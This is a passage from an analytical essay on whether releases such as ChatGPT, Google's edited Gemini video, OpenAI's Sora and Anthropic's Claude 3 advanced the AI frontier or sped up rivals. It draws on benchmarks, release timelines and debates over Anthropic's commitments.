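Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is weaker evidence of a reaction to ChatGPT than it seems, because Microsoft would probably have invested heavily anyway. The company extended its partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly with another $10 billion. In October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, the *Wall Street Journal* had already reported talks about further investment. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had been pressing his managers to use OpenAI's models since the success of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. ChatGPT may have increased the sum or sped up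 the deal.

Investors also funded other developers. By mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, including from Google and Amazon, and had grown to about 500 employees. Some of that funding, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came before ChatGPT. It is hard to tell how much of the rest was due to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Anthropic's own models.

### Was a similar product coming soon anyway?

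Pichai said in the same talk that, in a different world, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many problems in 2022 and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

Without ChatGPT, Google might have taken much longer than a few months. About four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that Google would not yet let people produce text and images "en masse without any controls". He did not think it would be responsible for Google to be the company driving that. His statement is better evidence of Google's plans in November 2022 than Pichai's, because Ghahramani did not know what was coming, while Pichai was explaining three years later why Google had been second.

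But the argument doesn't depend on Google. Anthropic had Claude, though it might have kept holding it back. OpenAI was also going to release GPT-4, the case Christiano relied on. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because of the large gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do. He expected that gap would have closed eventually anyway, "probably at the GPT-4 release".

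Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's essay. He considered ChatGPT's success far from inevitable, because no capabilities-focused laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF programme, and many of the people at Anthropic were the same. But DeepMind had published Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022. This weakens his point but does not refute it, because one of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had previously led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models.

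Habryka later pointed to Bing's chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next-best alternative to RLHF, and he took its behaviour as a sign that RLHF was what made a chatbot viable as a product. But outsiders had only guessed how Microsoft trained it, and it ran on a different model from ChatGPT and could search the web, so comparing the two is a poor test of his claim.

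### How much did ChatGPT speed up its rivals?

In the same exchange, in early 2023, Habryka first suggested that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano found this implausible because if every important event got credit on that scale, including GPT-3, the transformer and Google's early caution about scaling, the credits would add up to far more than the total. He preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

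Part of the disagreement disappeared when Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, which he guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Against that total, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that this would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if the increase lasted only a year. Including other effects, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

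Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending did, which might make each dollar three to five times as effective. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more than either of them expected. Soon afterwards the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

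Both men were open about guessing, and neither figure came from a detailed model. The answer also depends heavily on total spending. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high, because spending $50 billion at each of four large companies would mean hiring about 55,000 people, and suggested around $50 billion for the major companies together. At that total, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase, and Christiano's rule of thumb would imply something like 8 to 10 weeks instead of one or two. Christiano would presumably have objected that much less than $10 billion was extra.

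The "coming anyway" argument implies an upper limit on how much ChatGPT sped up research. If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public and on rivals in March 2023, ChatGPT brought that effect forward by about 15 weeks, and research could hardly have sped up by more than that. Habryka's range would require at least half of the 15 weeks to carry through to research, while Christiano's would require about a quarter at most. Much of the early response went into products based on existing models, which suggests a figure closer to Christiano's. The merger at Google, which neither man could take into account in January, suggests a higher one. The 15-week limit would be too low if, without ChatGPT, GPT-4 had come out only through the API or in some other form that the public ignored.

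Several weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of the speed-up, though there is a real chance it was a few months. Under the effect-based definition, ChatGPT probably advanced the frontier much more than its small capability gain would suggest.

Weeks may not be the best measure of the harm or benefit. Habryka worried at least as much about the number of companies in the race. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the smaller laboratories and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Another commenter expected large firms to favour regulation they could afford and smaller competitors could not. ChatGPT also made governments aware of risks that Amodei had worried about for years, and he testified about them to the US Senate in July 2023.

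Christiano added that hiding progress leads people to underestimate AI for longer, so they invest less now but increase spending more abruptly once they find out. He thought effects like this would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. The same reasoning applies to holding back a finished chatbot.

Amodei has claimed that withholding Claude gained the world a few months. Anthropic held Claude back for roughly three months before ChatGPT came out, so if an earlier release would have caused the same stir, Anthropic delayed the public race by about that long. The effect on research would have been much smaller. Christiano estimated that a launch 15 weeks early sped up research by one to four weeks, which implies that a three-month delay slowed it by between one and three and a half weeks. The delay would be shorter still if Claude, coming from a little-known company,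 would have attracted less attention than ChatGPT, or if rumours about Claude led OpenAI to launch sooner.

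## Google's edited Gemini video and OpenAI's Sora preview

Anybody could try ChatGPT, so Google knew at the end of 2022 what it had to match, but a demo-only release gives rivals much less information. Google published a video of its new Gemini model on 6 December 2023, and OpenAI previewed its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024. The public could not test what either company showed, and the same was true of the coding agent Devin a month later. Google's video exaggerated a modest gain, and there is no public evidence that it led any rival to change its plans. Sora was a larger advance, and four competing products appeared within about four months, but most of them may already have been in development.

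### What Google's video showed

In "Hands-on with Gemini", a person draws, gestures and moves objects on a table while asking questions aloud. Gemini seems to watch and answer immediately by voice. It follows a ball of paper under three moving cups, recognises rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures, and invents a guessing game with a map. TechCrunch reported that the video reached a million views in about a day.

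Google had given Gemini typed prompts and still images from the footage. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post Google published the same day, includes many of the prompts. When Google's team showed Gemini the three hand gestures one at a time, it described an open hand, a person knocking on a wooden door, and a symbol for the number two. Gemini named the game only after the team put all three images in one prompt and added the hint that it was a game.

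For the cup trick, the team explained the format and wrote out the ball's position after each of two swaps before asking about a third. Chen admitted that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused the model. The team also typed in the rules of the map game, which Gemini had not invented, along with examples of a right and a wrong guess. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* adds that Gemini worked out what a rubber duck was made of after being told in a typed prompt that the duck squeaked.

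Google had disclosed part of this. The video's description said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and it linked to Chen's post. But viewers had to expand the description to see the link, and nothing in the video suggested that the prompts were typed. Oriol Vinyals, who helped lead the Gemini project, then posted a clip of how the model really worked, in which each text reply took four or five seconds, according to Android Authority.

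Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video was "completely real" apart from some shortening (Robison, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, 2023). Gemini seems to have produced the answers, but the conversation in the video never took place. Google agreed to unlist the video after an inquiry by an advertising watchdog, which did not rule on whether the video was misleading (BBB National Programs, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini*, 2024).

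Google's demonstration used still images, but Gemini also received stills in Google's own video benchmarks, which gave it 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip. The hints, the missing delays and the staff's selection of frames for the demonstration were more misleading than the use of stills.

### What Gemini Ultra's scores showed

Google did not say which version of Gemini appeared in the video. TechCrunch thought it was probably Ultra, the largest. Google first offered Ultra to the public in February 2024, as part of a $20-a-month subscription (Fortune, 2024). Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), compared Ultra with GPT-4, which was then nine months old.

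| Benchmark | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), 32 sampled answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, five worked examples in the prompt | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| MMMU (college-level questions about images), one attempt | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| HellaSwag (choose the likely continuation of a text) | 87.8% | 95.3% |

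Google emphasised Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on the MMLU benchmark because it was the first score above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. To get it, Google had Ultra write out its reasoning 32 times for each question and used the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, Google used the answer Ultra gave without written reasoning. GPT-4 scored 87.3% when Google tested it in a similar way through OpenAI's API. With the more usual method of including five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 led by 2.7 points.

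Google's claimed gain of more than five points on MMMU also depended on how the models were compared. Ultra scored 62.4% when Google took the majority answer from 32 attempts, while GPT-4 had a single attempt. With one attempt each, Ultra led by 2.6 points, and GPT-4 did better in science and business.

Small differences on these tests may not mean much. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to HellaSwag raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, though the prompt was slightly different.

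Ultra beat earlier systems by clearer margins at understanding video, scoring 54.7% against 46.3% on one perception test, but Google did not include GPT-4 in that comparison. Google had not yet tested Ultra on audio, even though spoken conversation was the most striking part of the video. On these figures, Ultra advanced the frontier modestly under the capability-based definition, though the video made the gain look much larger.

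### Did any rival respond to the video?

Alphabet's shares rose 5.3% the day after the Gemini launch, adding more than $87 billion to the company's value, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Rallies as Gemini Release Eases Fears Over AI Position* (2023). Investors were reacting to the whole launch rather than to the video.

In an internal memo, Google asked a team to work on a response to ChatGPT. Nothing comparable has become public for the Gemini video. The best candidate for a response is GPT-4o, which OpenAI presented in May 2024 with a live demonstration of the kind of conversation that Google had staged. BGR compared the two demonstrations in *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Nailed The Live Demo That Google Had To Fake*. OpenAI may have had Google in mind when it noted in *Hello GPT‑4o* that its clips ran at real speed.

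But MediaPost's *OpenAI GPT-4o Gets Real-Time Conversational* pointed out that ChatGPT had been able to see, hear and speak in an early form since September 2023, more than two months before Google's video. So OpenAI was already working on these abilities. The video could have influenced how OpenAI staged its own demonstration, but that would not have made the model arrive sooner.

Rivals also had little reason to hurry. They could read the real prompts in Chen's post on the first day, and OpenAI could have tried those prompts on GPT-4, which already accepted images. The BBC judged that, without the editing, Gemini's abilities were very similar to GPT-4's.

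### What OpenAI claimed for Sora

Sora was harder to dismiss than Google's Gemini video. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) presented a model that could generate up to a minute of high-definition video from a written description, while public generators of the time, such as Runway's Gen-2, made clips of a few seconds.

Sora is a diffusion model, which learns to make images or video by removing noise. OpenAI first trained a network to compress video into a smaller numerical form, and then cut the result into "spacetime patches", each covering a small area of the picture over a short time. During training, random noise partly covers the patches of a real clip. In the standard form of the method, the noisy version is

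$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean clip, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the noise increases. The model sees $x_t$ and a caption and tries to predict $x_0$. To generate a new video, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and a decoder turns the finished patches into pixels.

The network that removes the noise is a transformer, the design language models use, so OpenAI called Sora a diffusion transformer. A transformer can relate any patch to any other, including patches from much earlier in the clip. This helps Sora keep a person's appearance the same when they leave the frame and return, though OpenAI said it did this often but not always.

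OpenAI also reported that training on videos at their original shape and length, instead of cropping them, improved the framing. It used another model to write detailed captions for the training videos, and had GPT expand users' short prompts in the same style. But it withheld the model and implementation details, so nobody could have rebuilt Sora from the report.

The report contains no benchmark scores. Its evidence is sample videos, some of which show quality improving with more training computation. OpenAI selected the samples, and even these had visible faults. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes one of pirate ships battling in a cup of coffee, in which the rim of the cup rises out of the waves after the camera moves. OpenAI acknowledged that Sora handled shattering glass badly and that objects could suddenly appear.

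Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also asked people on Twitter for prompts that day and posted some of the results. These are better evidence than OpenAI's own examples because outsiders chose the subjects, though only OpenAI knew how many attempts it had thrown away.

A few artists and film-makers got access to Sora that spring. One group, the Toronto collective shy kids, used it to make *Air Head*, a short film about a man with a balloon for a head. Patrick Cederberg, a member of the collective, told the visual-effects site fxguide in April 2024 that they had generated perhaps 300 times as much footage as they used. They also had to remove unwanted details by hand, correct the balloon's colour, adjust the speed of some shots and enlarge the low-resolution output, so the finished film reflected skilled editing as well as Sora's capabilities.

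### The released version

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, almost ten months after the preview. The released model, Sora Turbo, was much faster than the previewed model, but its clips were limited to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had advertised. Subscribers on the $20 plan could at first make clips of only up to five seconds. OpenAI warned that the model often produced unrealistic physics and struggled with complicated actions.

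The shorter clips do not prove that OpenAI exaggerated in February, because a company can spend much more computing power on one sample for a website than on videos for every subscriber. The preview showed the best that OpenAI could produce, with unknown cost and effort, and the released product was limited to what the company could afford to sell.

Sora was a real capability gain in February 2024, but outsiders could only partly verify it. A generated clip is the model's output, so anyone could see that it lasted a minute and mostly stayed coherent. Viewers could not check Google's video in the same way, because a film of a conversation cannot show what input the model received. The Sora clips did not show how often the model succeeded, how long it took or how well a user could control it.

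Sora's February preview showed a significant advance in the private frontier of video generation, but it was not yet a product that people could use. By the time Sora reached the public, other companies had been offering strong video models for months, and the released version, Sora Turbo, probably did not advance the public frontier.

### The products that followed

| Product | Developer | Announced | Days after Sora's preview | Early access |
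|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Google | 14 May 2024 | 89 | Selected creators and a waiting list |
| Kling | Kuaishou | 6 June 2024 | 112 | Testers in China |
| Dream Machine | Luma | 12 June 2024 | 118 | Open to the public |
| Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | 17 June 2024 | 123 | Paying customers about two weeks later |

The four launches in five weeks may have been a rush to catch up with Sora, but they could also have a common cause. William Peebles and Saining Xie had published the diffusion transformer for images in December 2022, and any company that began adapting it to video the next year might have had a product by mid-2024. Peebles later helped lead the work on Sora, so OpenAI had a head start with the method, but other companies could use it too.

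Google had clearly started earlier. OpenAI's references include Google's Imagen Video from 2022 and a 2023 paper in which researchers from Google and Stanford used a transformer for video diffusion. Google listed both among the projects that Veo built on. Sora could have influenced when Google announced Veo or how much computing power the project received, but it did not start the work. Google announced a successor, Veo 2, on 16 December 2024, a week after Sora's release. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts Veo 2 video generator, upgraded Imagen 3* (2024) reported that Veo 2 could make clips of up to two minutes, though early testers were limited to eight seconds. A week is too short to train such a model, so Sora's release affected the announcement date at most.

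Runway had been selling video generators since 2023, and that December it announced a long-term project on "world models", which learn to simulate an environment. On the day of Sora's preview, Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, wrote "game on" on Twitter. The post shows that he saw Sora as competition, but not that Runway released its Gen-3 model any sooner because of it.

The evidence is better for Kling. Kuaishou, the Chinese short-video company that made it, said the model took a technical approach similar to Sora's. OpenAI's preview may have influenced the design, but Kuaishou also had a marketing reason to mention a famous competitor. Luma had worked mainly on 3D models, so Dream Machine was a change of direction, but there is no good public evidence that Sora caused the change.

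The clearest responses came from outside the large companies. In March 2024, HPC-AI Tech released Open-Sora and a group at Peking University started the Open-Sora Plan. Both set out to reproduce Sora openly, much as Naver had aimed to make a Korean GPT-3. Their names and stated aims are much stronger evidence that they were responding to Sora than a launch date alone would be.

### What a demonstration can tell rivals

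A demonstration can show rivals that something is possible. Suppose a company would need $50 million to build a video model, and success would be worth $100 million. The project is worth starting if the company puts the chance of success above 50%. If the Sora preview raises its estimate from 30% to 80%, the company starts a project it would otherwise have put off. A company that already put the chance at 60% would have started without the preview.

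This may explain why the Gemini video had so little effect, since OpenAI already knew that a model could interpret pictures and hold a conversation. Rivals probably learned more from Sora, because few people had expected minute-long clips so soon. Google and Runway were already committed to video generation, so the preview would have mattered more to companies still deciding whether to pursue it.

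A demonstration can also help rivals choose a method. Sora's main techniques were all public, but so were many alternatives, and rivals could not be sure which would work best with far more computation. OpenAI reported that diffusion transformers scaled well for video, which could have saved some teams months of experiments, even without the details. Rivals would have learned almost nothing about methods from Google's video, and Google had no new method to reveal in it.

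Fear of losing customers can provoke competitors even if the demonstration that caused it is misleading. The producer Tyler Perry said in February 2024 that he had paused an $800 million expansion of his film studio after seeing Sora's clips, though he could not yet use it. A company selling video tools would have had reason to worry that other customers would also change their plans. But OpenAI announced Sora ten months before selling it, which warned its rivals and gave them time to win those customers themselves.

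Some knowledge spreads when researchers change employers, without a demonstration or a release. Tim Brooks, who had led Sora's development with Peebles, moved to Google DeepMind in October 2024, where he could help with later video models in ways that published clips could not.

Sora probably sped up Kuaishou and the open reproductions by a few weeks to a few months, and Google and Runway by very little. These are rough guesses, because no budget or schedule from before February 2024 is public. Under the effect-based definition, Sora probably advanced the frontier in video, but whether it sped up AI development in general is much less clear.

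### The end of Sora as a product

OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, with an app for sharing generated videos. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026), the invitation-only app had 100,000 downloads on its first day and reportedly reached a million faster than ChatGPT. By January 2026, the app had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States.

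In December 2025 Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license characters for Sora, The Standard reported. But on 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would shut Sora down, and VentureBeat relayed a report that the Disney deal was off. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* lists 26 April as the last day for the app and website, and 24 September for the API.

Sora used a lot of computing power, which was scarce at every leading developer. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) explained that OpenAI wanted to focus on business products as competition from Anthropic and Google increased. The research team stayed to work on simulating the physical world for robots, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

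OpenAI's decision also shows why a race in video doesn't necessarily speed up AI as a whole. Chips that are generating video are not available for training language models or agents. If Sora's preview led a rival to move chips and researchers into video, the preview may have slowed that rival's work on more general systems.

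## Claude 3 in March 2024: a dispute over what counts as advancing the frontier

On 4 March 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI previewed Sora, Anthropic announced Claude 3, a family of three language models. Customers could try the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, immediately. Anthropic claimed that Opus led the field, which angered some people who believed the company had promised not to take the lead. People argued about Anthropic's honesty and about what it means to advance the frontier.

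### What Anthropic had said

In its March 2023 statement of views, Anthropic said it generally kept its capabilities research unpublished "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Neither sentence rules out selling the best model on the market, since the first is about publishing research and in the second Anthropic promises only to take care. The firmer commitments it planned to make soon would limit how capable its models could become before it met certain safety standards, and would not depend on what rivals had released.

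Amodei left more room for misunderstanding in interviews. On one podcast he said Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or stir up excitement about the latest advances, and could do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". On another he said Anthropic had not caused the acceleration of late 2022 and early 2023, but had afterwards done a lot to stay on the frontier. Listeners could take staying on the frontier to mean being level with the leader or slightly behind.

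Some people had heard something stronger in private. After talking to Amodei, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. After Claude 3 came out, Gwern, the essayist who had argued for scaling, described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and that it would wait for a competitor to release something better before doing so itself.

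Gwern thought the first two Claude models fitted this policy. Epoch AI gives Claude 2, from July 2023, an ECI score of 119.5, well below the original GPT-4's 126.2. But Anthropic may have released weaker models because it couldn't yet build better ones, so these launches are weak evidence of restraint. Its decision to withhold Claude in 2022 is better evidence.

Anthropic staff disputed that there had been a commitment. A researcher who joined in 2023 had talked regularly to senior staff before joining and had never understood the company to rule out advancing the state of the art. He remembered them saying they wanted to choose release dates carefully and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, but he took these as thoughts about strategy, not commitments. He attributed the disagreement to an honest misunderstanding that had grown as people repeated it. A critic later raised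 the matter with several other employees and reported that some said staying behind the frontier might have been a priority for a while but was never an explicit policy.

Critics replied that Anthropic had benefited from the misunderstanding, if it was one. Some people had invested in the company or joined it partly because they thought it would hold back, and Anthropic had not publicly corrected them.

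Amodei probably described something like a second-best rule in 2022, since both Moskovitz and Gwern remembered one. But no written version is public, and listeners can easily mistake a description of current strategy for a promise. Moskovitz's version includes the word "meaningfully", so whether Claude 3 broke the rule depends on how large the capability gain was.

### How large the gain was

Anthropic's announcement described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Willison wrote in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* that it was a big deal for Opus to consistently beat GPT-4 on self-reported scores, because no other model had done so since GPT-4's release about a year earlier. Gemini Ultra's results against GPT-4 had been mixed.

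| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.8% | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.1% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67.0% | 74.4% |
| HellaSwag (text continuation) | 95.4% | 95.3% | 87.8% |

The developers' testing methods differed slightly, so small gaps between their results mean little. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* describes an independent trial in which the writer gave Claude 3 the same challenges he had given Gemini Ultra a couple of weeks earlier. He had found Ultra worse than GPT-4 Turbo in several ways, but he thought Claude 3 was "the real deal".

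The main objection was that Anthropic had compared Opus with an old version of GPT-4. OpenAI had offered a newer one, GPT-4 Turbo, since November 2023, and it scored higher than Opus on every benchmark where people could find results for both. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo model. But those engineers had optimised their prompts for the tests, and Anthropic had presumably not done the same for Opus. There was also no known GPT-4 Turbo score for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which Opus had a large lead over an older GPT-4.

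Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo performed similarly in outsiders' tests. One person tried them on 267 *New York Times* word-grouping puzzles, with three prompts for each, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 to Opus's 27.3. Another found Opus very slightly ahead on his own benchmark. In early results from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, users preferred Opus to the original GPT-4 but not to GPT-4 Turbo.

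The ECI results are similar. In one edition, Opus scores 126.9 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, a gain of 1.1 points. The 90% interval for Opus, 124.5 to 131.9, includes GPT-4's score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In a later edition, the gap shrinks to 0.3 points, and the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo is half a point behind Opus.

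Epoch dates Opus to 29 February, which means that GPT-4 had held the record for 352 days. At the non-reasoning trend of 6 points a year, the expected step was

$$6\times\frac{352}{365}\approx 5.8\text{ points}$$

Opus gained about a fifth of that in the earlier edition and about a twentieth in the later one. Epoch's other estimate for the period, 8.3 points a year, would make the expected step 8.0 points, and the gain would look even smaller by comparison.

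GPT-4 was very strong for its time, which explains part of the shortfall. It is roughly 3 points above a straight line fitted to Epoch's record-setting non-reasoning models, while Claude 3 Opus is roughly 3 points below that line. The public frontier was therefore ahead of the trend in March 2023 and behind it a year later, even with Opus included.

### Did Claude 3 advance the frontier?

Claude 3 advanced the frontier under a literal, capability-based definition. Opus scored higher than any earlier model on the best index available, and Anthropic advertised it as the leader. One critic thought the announcement was misleading either way, because the marketing was false if Opus did not outperform its peers, and if it did, Anthropic had misled people by leading them to expect restraint.

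Small gains can also add up, which is a good argument against excusing a release because its gain was small. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, the ECI record rose by 3.8 points in four steps, none larger than 1.2. If a rule permitted any small step, companies could take turns and raise the frontier a long way without any of them breaking the rule.

Those who thought Claude 3 had not meaningfully advanced the frontier pointed out that it was comparable to a model OpenAI had released a year earlier. OpenAI had surely kept working and probably had something better in development. If so, Claude 3 Opus did not advance the private frontier, and OpenAI learned little from it about what was possible. Opus also cost more than GPT-4 Turbo, so customers had little reason to switch unless they preferred its answers. Willison lists Opus at $15 per million input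 tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and GPT-4 Turbo at $10 and $30.

On the evidence, releasing Claude 3 was compatible with a promise not to advance the frontier *meaningfully*, but not with a promise to release only second-best models. Anthropic's marketing was harder to reconcile with either promise. Some people disregarded the marketing because companies routinely exaggerate and their technical staff may disagree with the advertisements. Others objected that nobody could hold a company to its promises if its public claims did not count as evidence.

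The online discussion *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?* offers another reading, in which advancing the frontier means increasing the risk of an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or its future. One participant thought that Claude 3 beat other models on some benchmarks but left this risk close to zero. Another suggested that Amodei might no longer consider a better language model a meaningful advance, and could therefore release one without breaking his word.

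This reading fits the worry behind the promise, but it makes the promise hard to enforce. Anthropic's public statement was about the rate of capabilities progress in general, and a series of harmless models can still bring a dangerous one closer. An investor who heard in 2022 that Anthropic would not advance the frontier would hardly have assumed that the promise excluded its main product.

### Did OpenAI move faster?

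Several observers expected Claude 3 to provoke OpenAI. One did not think Altman would let people keep believing that Claude was better than ChatGPT. Another, who planned to switch to Claude himself, could easily imagine an internal email telling OpenAI staff to move faster before too many customers switched too.

A third commentator doubted that Claude 3 would make OpenAI release its next model sooner. If OpenAI did release it three months early, he expected the company to be more likely to cut safety testing or product development than training, since the model had to beat Claude 3. He was more worried that a smaller lead would persuade OpenAI to put less of its future computing power and staff into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend.

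Epoch AI and Epoch AI's earlier list of models give the dates of OpenAI's releases around that time.

| OpenAI model | Date | Days since the previous release listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, first preview | 6 November 2023 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, second preview | 25 January 2024 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April version | 9 April 2024 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 34 |

The April version of GPT-4 Turbo took the ECI record back from Claude 3 within 36 days of Anthropic's announcement, but its release date is about what one would have predicted without Claude 3. OpenAI had previously updated GPT-4 Turbo in January, before Claude 3 was released, and the interval between versions was similar then.

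GPT-4o came sooner after the previous release, but OpenAI had been working on the model's voice and vision abilities since at least 2023. OpenAI presented it one day before Google released a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so if OpenAI timed the event to compete with anyone, the target was at least as likely to be Google as Anthropic. GPT-4.5, which several people expected OpenAI to rush out, did not appear until 27 February 2025, almost a year after Claude 3.

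None of this shows what happened to OpenAI's research budget, which could have grown without affecting its launches that spring. But no internal memo or reorganisation like those at Google after ChatGPT has come to light, and the launch dates do not suggest a rush.

Claude 3 came at the start of a period of frequent records, but this is poor evidence that it caused them, because developers had started work on many of the later models before they saw Opus. After GPT-4's long lead, Epoch counts 17 leading models between Claude 3 Opus and June 2026, which held the record for a median of about seven weeks. An earlier Epoch analysis estimated that AI progress accelerated in April 2024, a month after Claude 3's release, though that date is very uncertain.

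Claude 3 could also have sped up rivals by revealing technical ideas. Researchers can sometimes guess a method after hearing only that it works. For example, when OpenAI announced that a GPT model could insert text into the middle of a document, one outsider guessed how. The model only writes forwards, so OpenAI could have moved the middle of each training document to the end, after a marker, to teach the model to write the missing part last.

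The commentator who doubted that Claude 3 would change OpenAI's launch dates thought leaks like this might bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. Even that seems high for Claude 3, since Opus was about as capable as GPT-4 Turbo and its scores gave OpenAI few results to explain. The speed-up was probably close to zero, so Claude 3 probably did not advance the frontier under the effect-based definition, even though it took the lead.

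### The divided-investment argument

Some people thought Claude 3 might even slow OpenAI down by making investors less willing to fund it. If only OpenAI had the best version of a world-changing technology, it could charge high prices, and investors would pay a lot for a share of the profits. With several comparable products on the market, investors don't know which company will win, and competition lowers the winner's profits. One defender of the release compared a world in which investors give OpenAI $X$ billion with one in which they give OpenAI and Anthropic $X/3$ billion each.

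The argument depends on what happens to the total. Suppose investors would put $T$ into a single leader, but put $T'$ into the industry once the leader has a strong competitor, and the leader receives a share $s$ of it. The leader has less to spend only if

$$sT' < T$$

With two equal firms, $s$ is one half, so the leader receives less investment only if total investment less than doubles when the competitor arrives. In the defender's example, the total falls by a third, and OpenAI clearly slows down. But a second success can convince investors that the industry is worth more. If the total triples, each firm has more money than the single leader would have had.

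Critics doubted that Anthropic had made it meaningfully harder for OpenAI to raise money. Some of Anthropic's funding came from Google and Amazon, which might otherwise have spent it on their own models, and venture capitalists might have backed a different start-up. In either case, the money would not have gone to OpenAI. One participant still thought that diverting money from Google was good, because he expected Anthropic to spend it more safely. That benefit could exist even if AI progress did not slow.

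Anthropic's own fundraising also complicates the argument. According to a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Investors who believe this have a reason to spend more, and sooner. Some critics also thought the pitch contradicted what Amodei had told Moskovitz. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could get far ahead with models it did not release.

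Gwern also described how two strong firms might discourage new competitors. A newcomer would have to spend perhaps $10 billion to build a competitive model, knowing that the two leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing improvements they had held back. Fewer companies would enter the race, although the two leaders could keep racing each other.

Another objection is that a pause becomes harder to agree on as the number of leading companies grows. The defender accepted this in principle but replied that no such agreement was likely, so any pause would have to come from governments. The argument about divided investment is coherent, but there is no public evidence that Claude 3 reduced OpenAI's budget.

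### What Anthropic's position became

After the launch, someone asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. He reported that the company said it had no such policy and believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. So Anthropic rated the model higher than many of its defenders did.

Anthropic had published its formal rules in September 2023 in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic would not treat a model as safer just because competitors already sold equally dangerous ones, since every company could use that excuse in turn.

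This is very different from the second-best rule Gwern had described, which lets Anthropic match a competitor's release. Under the 2023 policy, release depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, not on whether the model was the best in the world or second-best. Gwern concluded that he should have read the policy more carefully. Another critic replied that nothing in it had announced a change, and that she had read it as describing how Anthropic would scale while staying at or behind the frontier.

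Anthropic's later releases leave little doubt that it has advanced the frontier. According to Epoch AI, it took the overall ECI record again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that pausing achieves little if an equally capable rival continues. That may be true, but it makes whether Anthropic pauses depend on a forecast of what its rivals would do, and that forecast is least likely to justify a pause when the race is close.

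## OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1: three releases and one alarm

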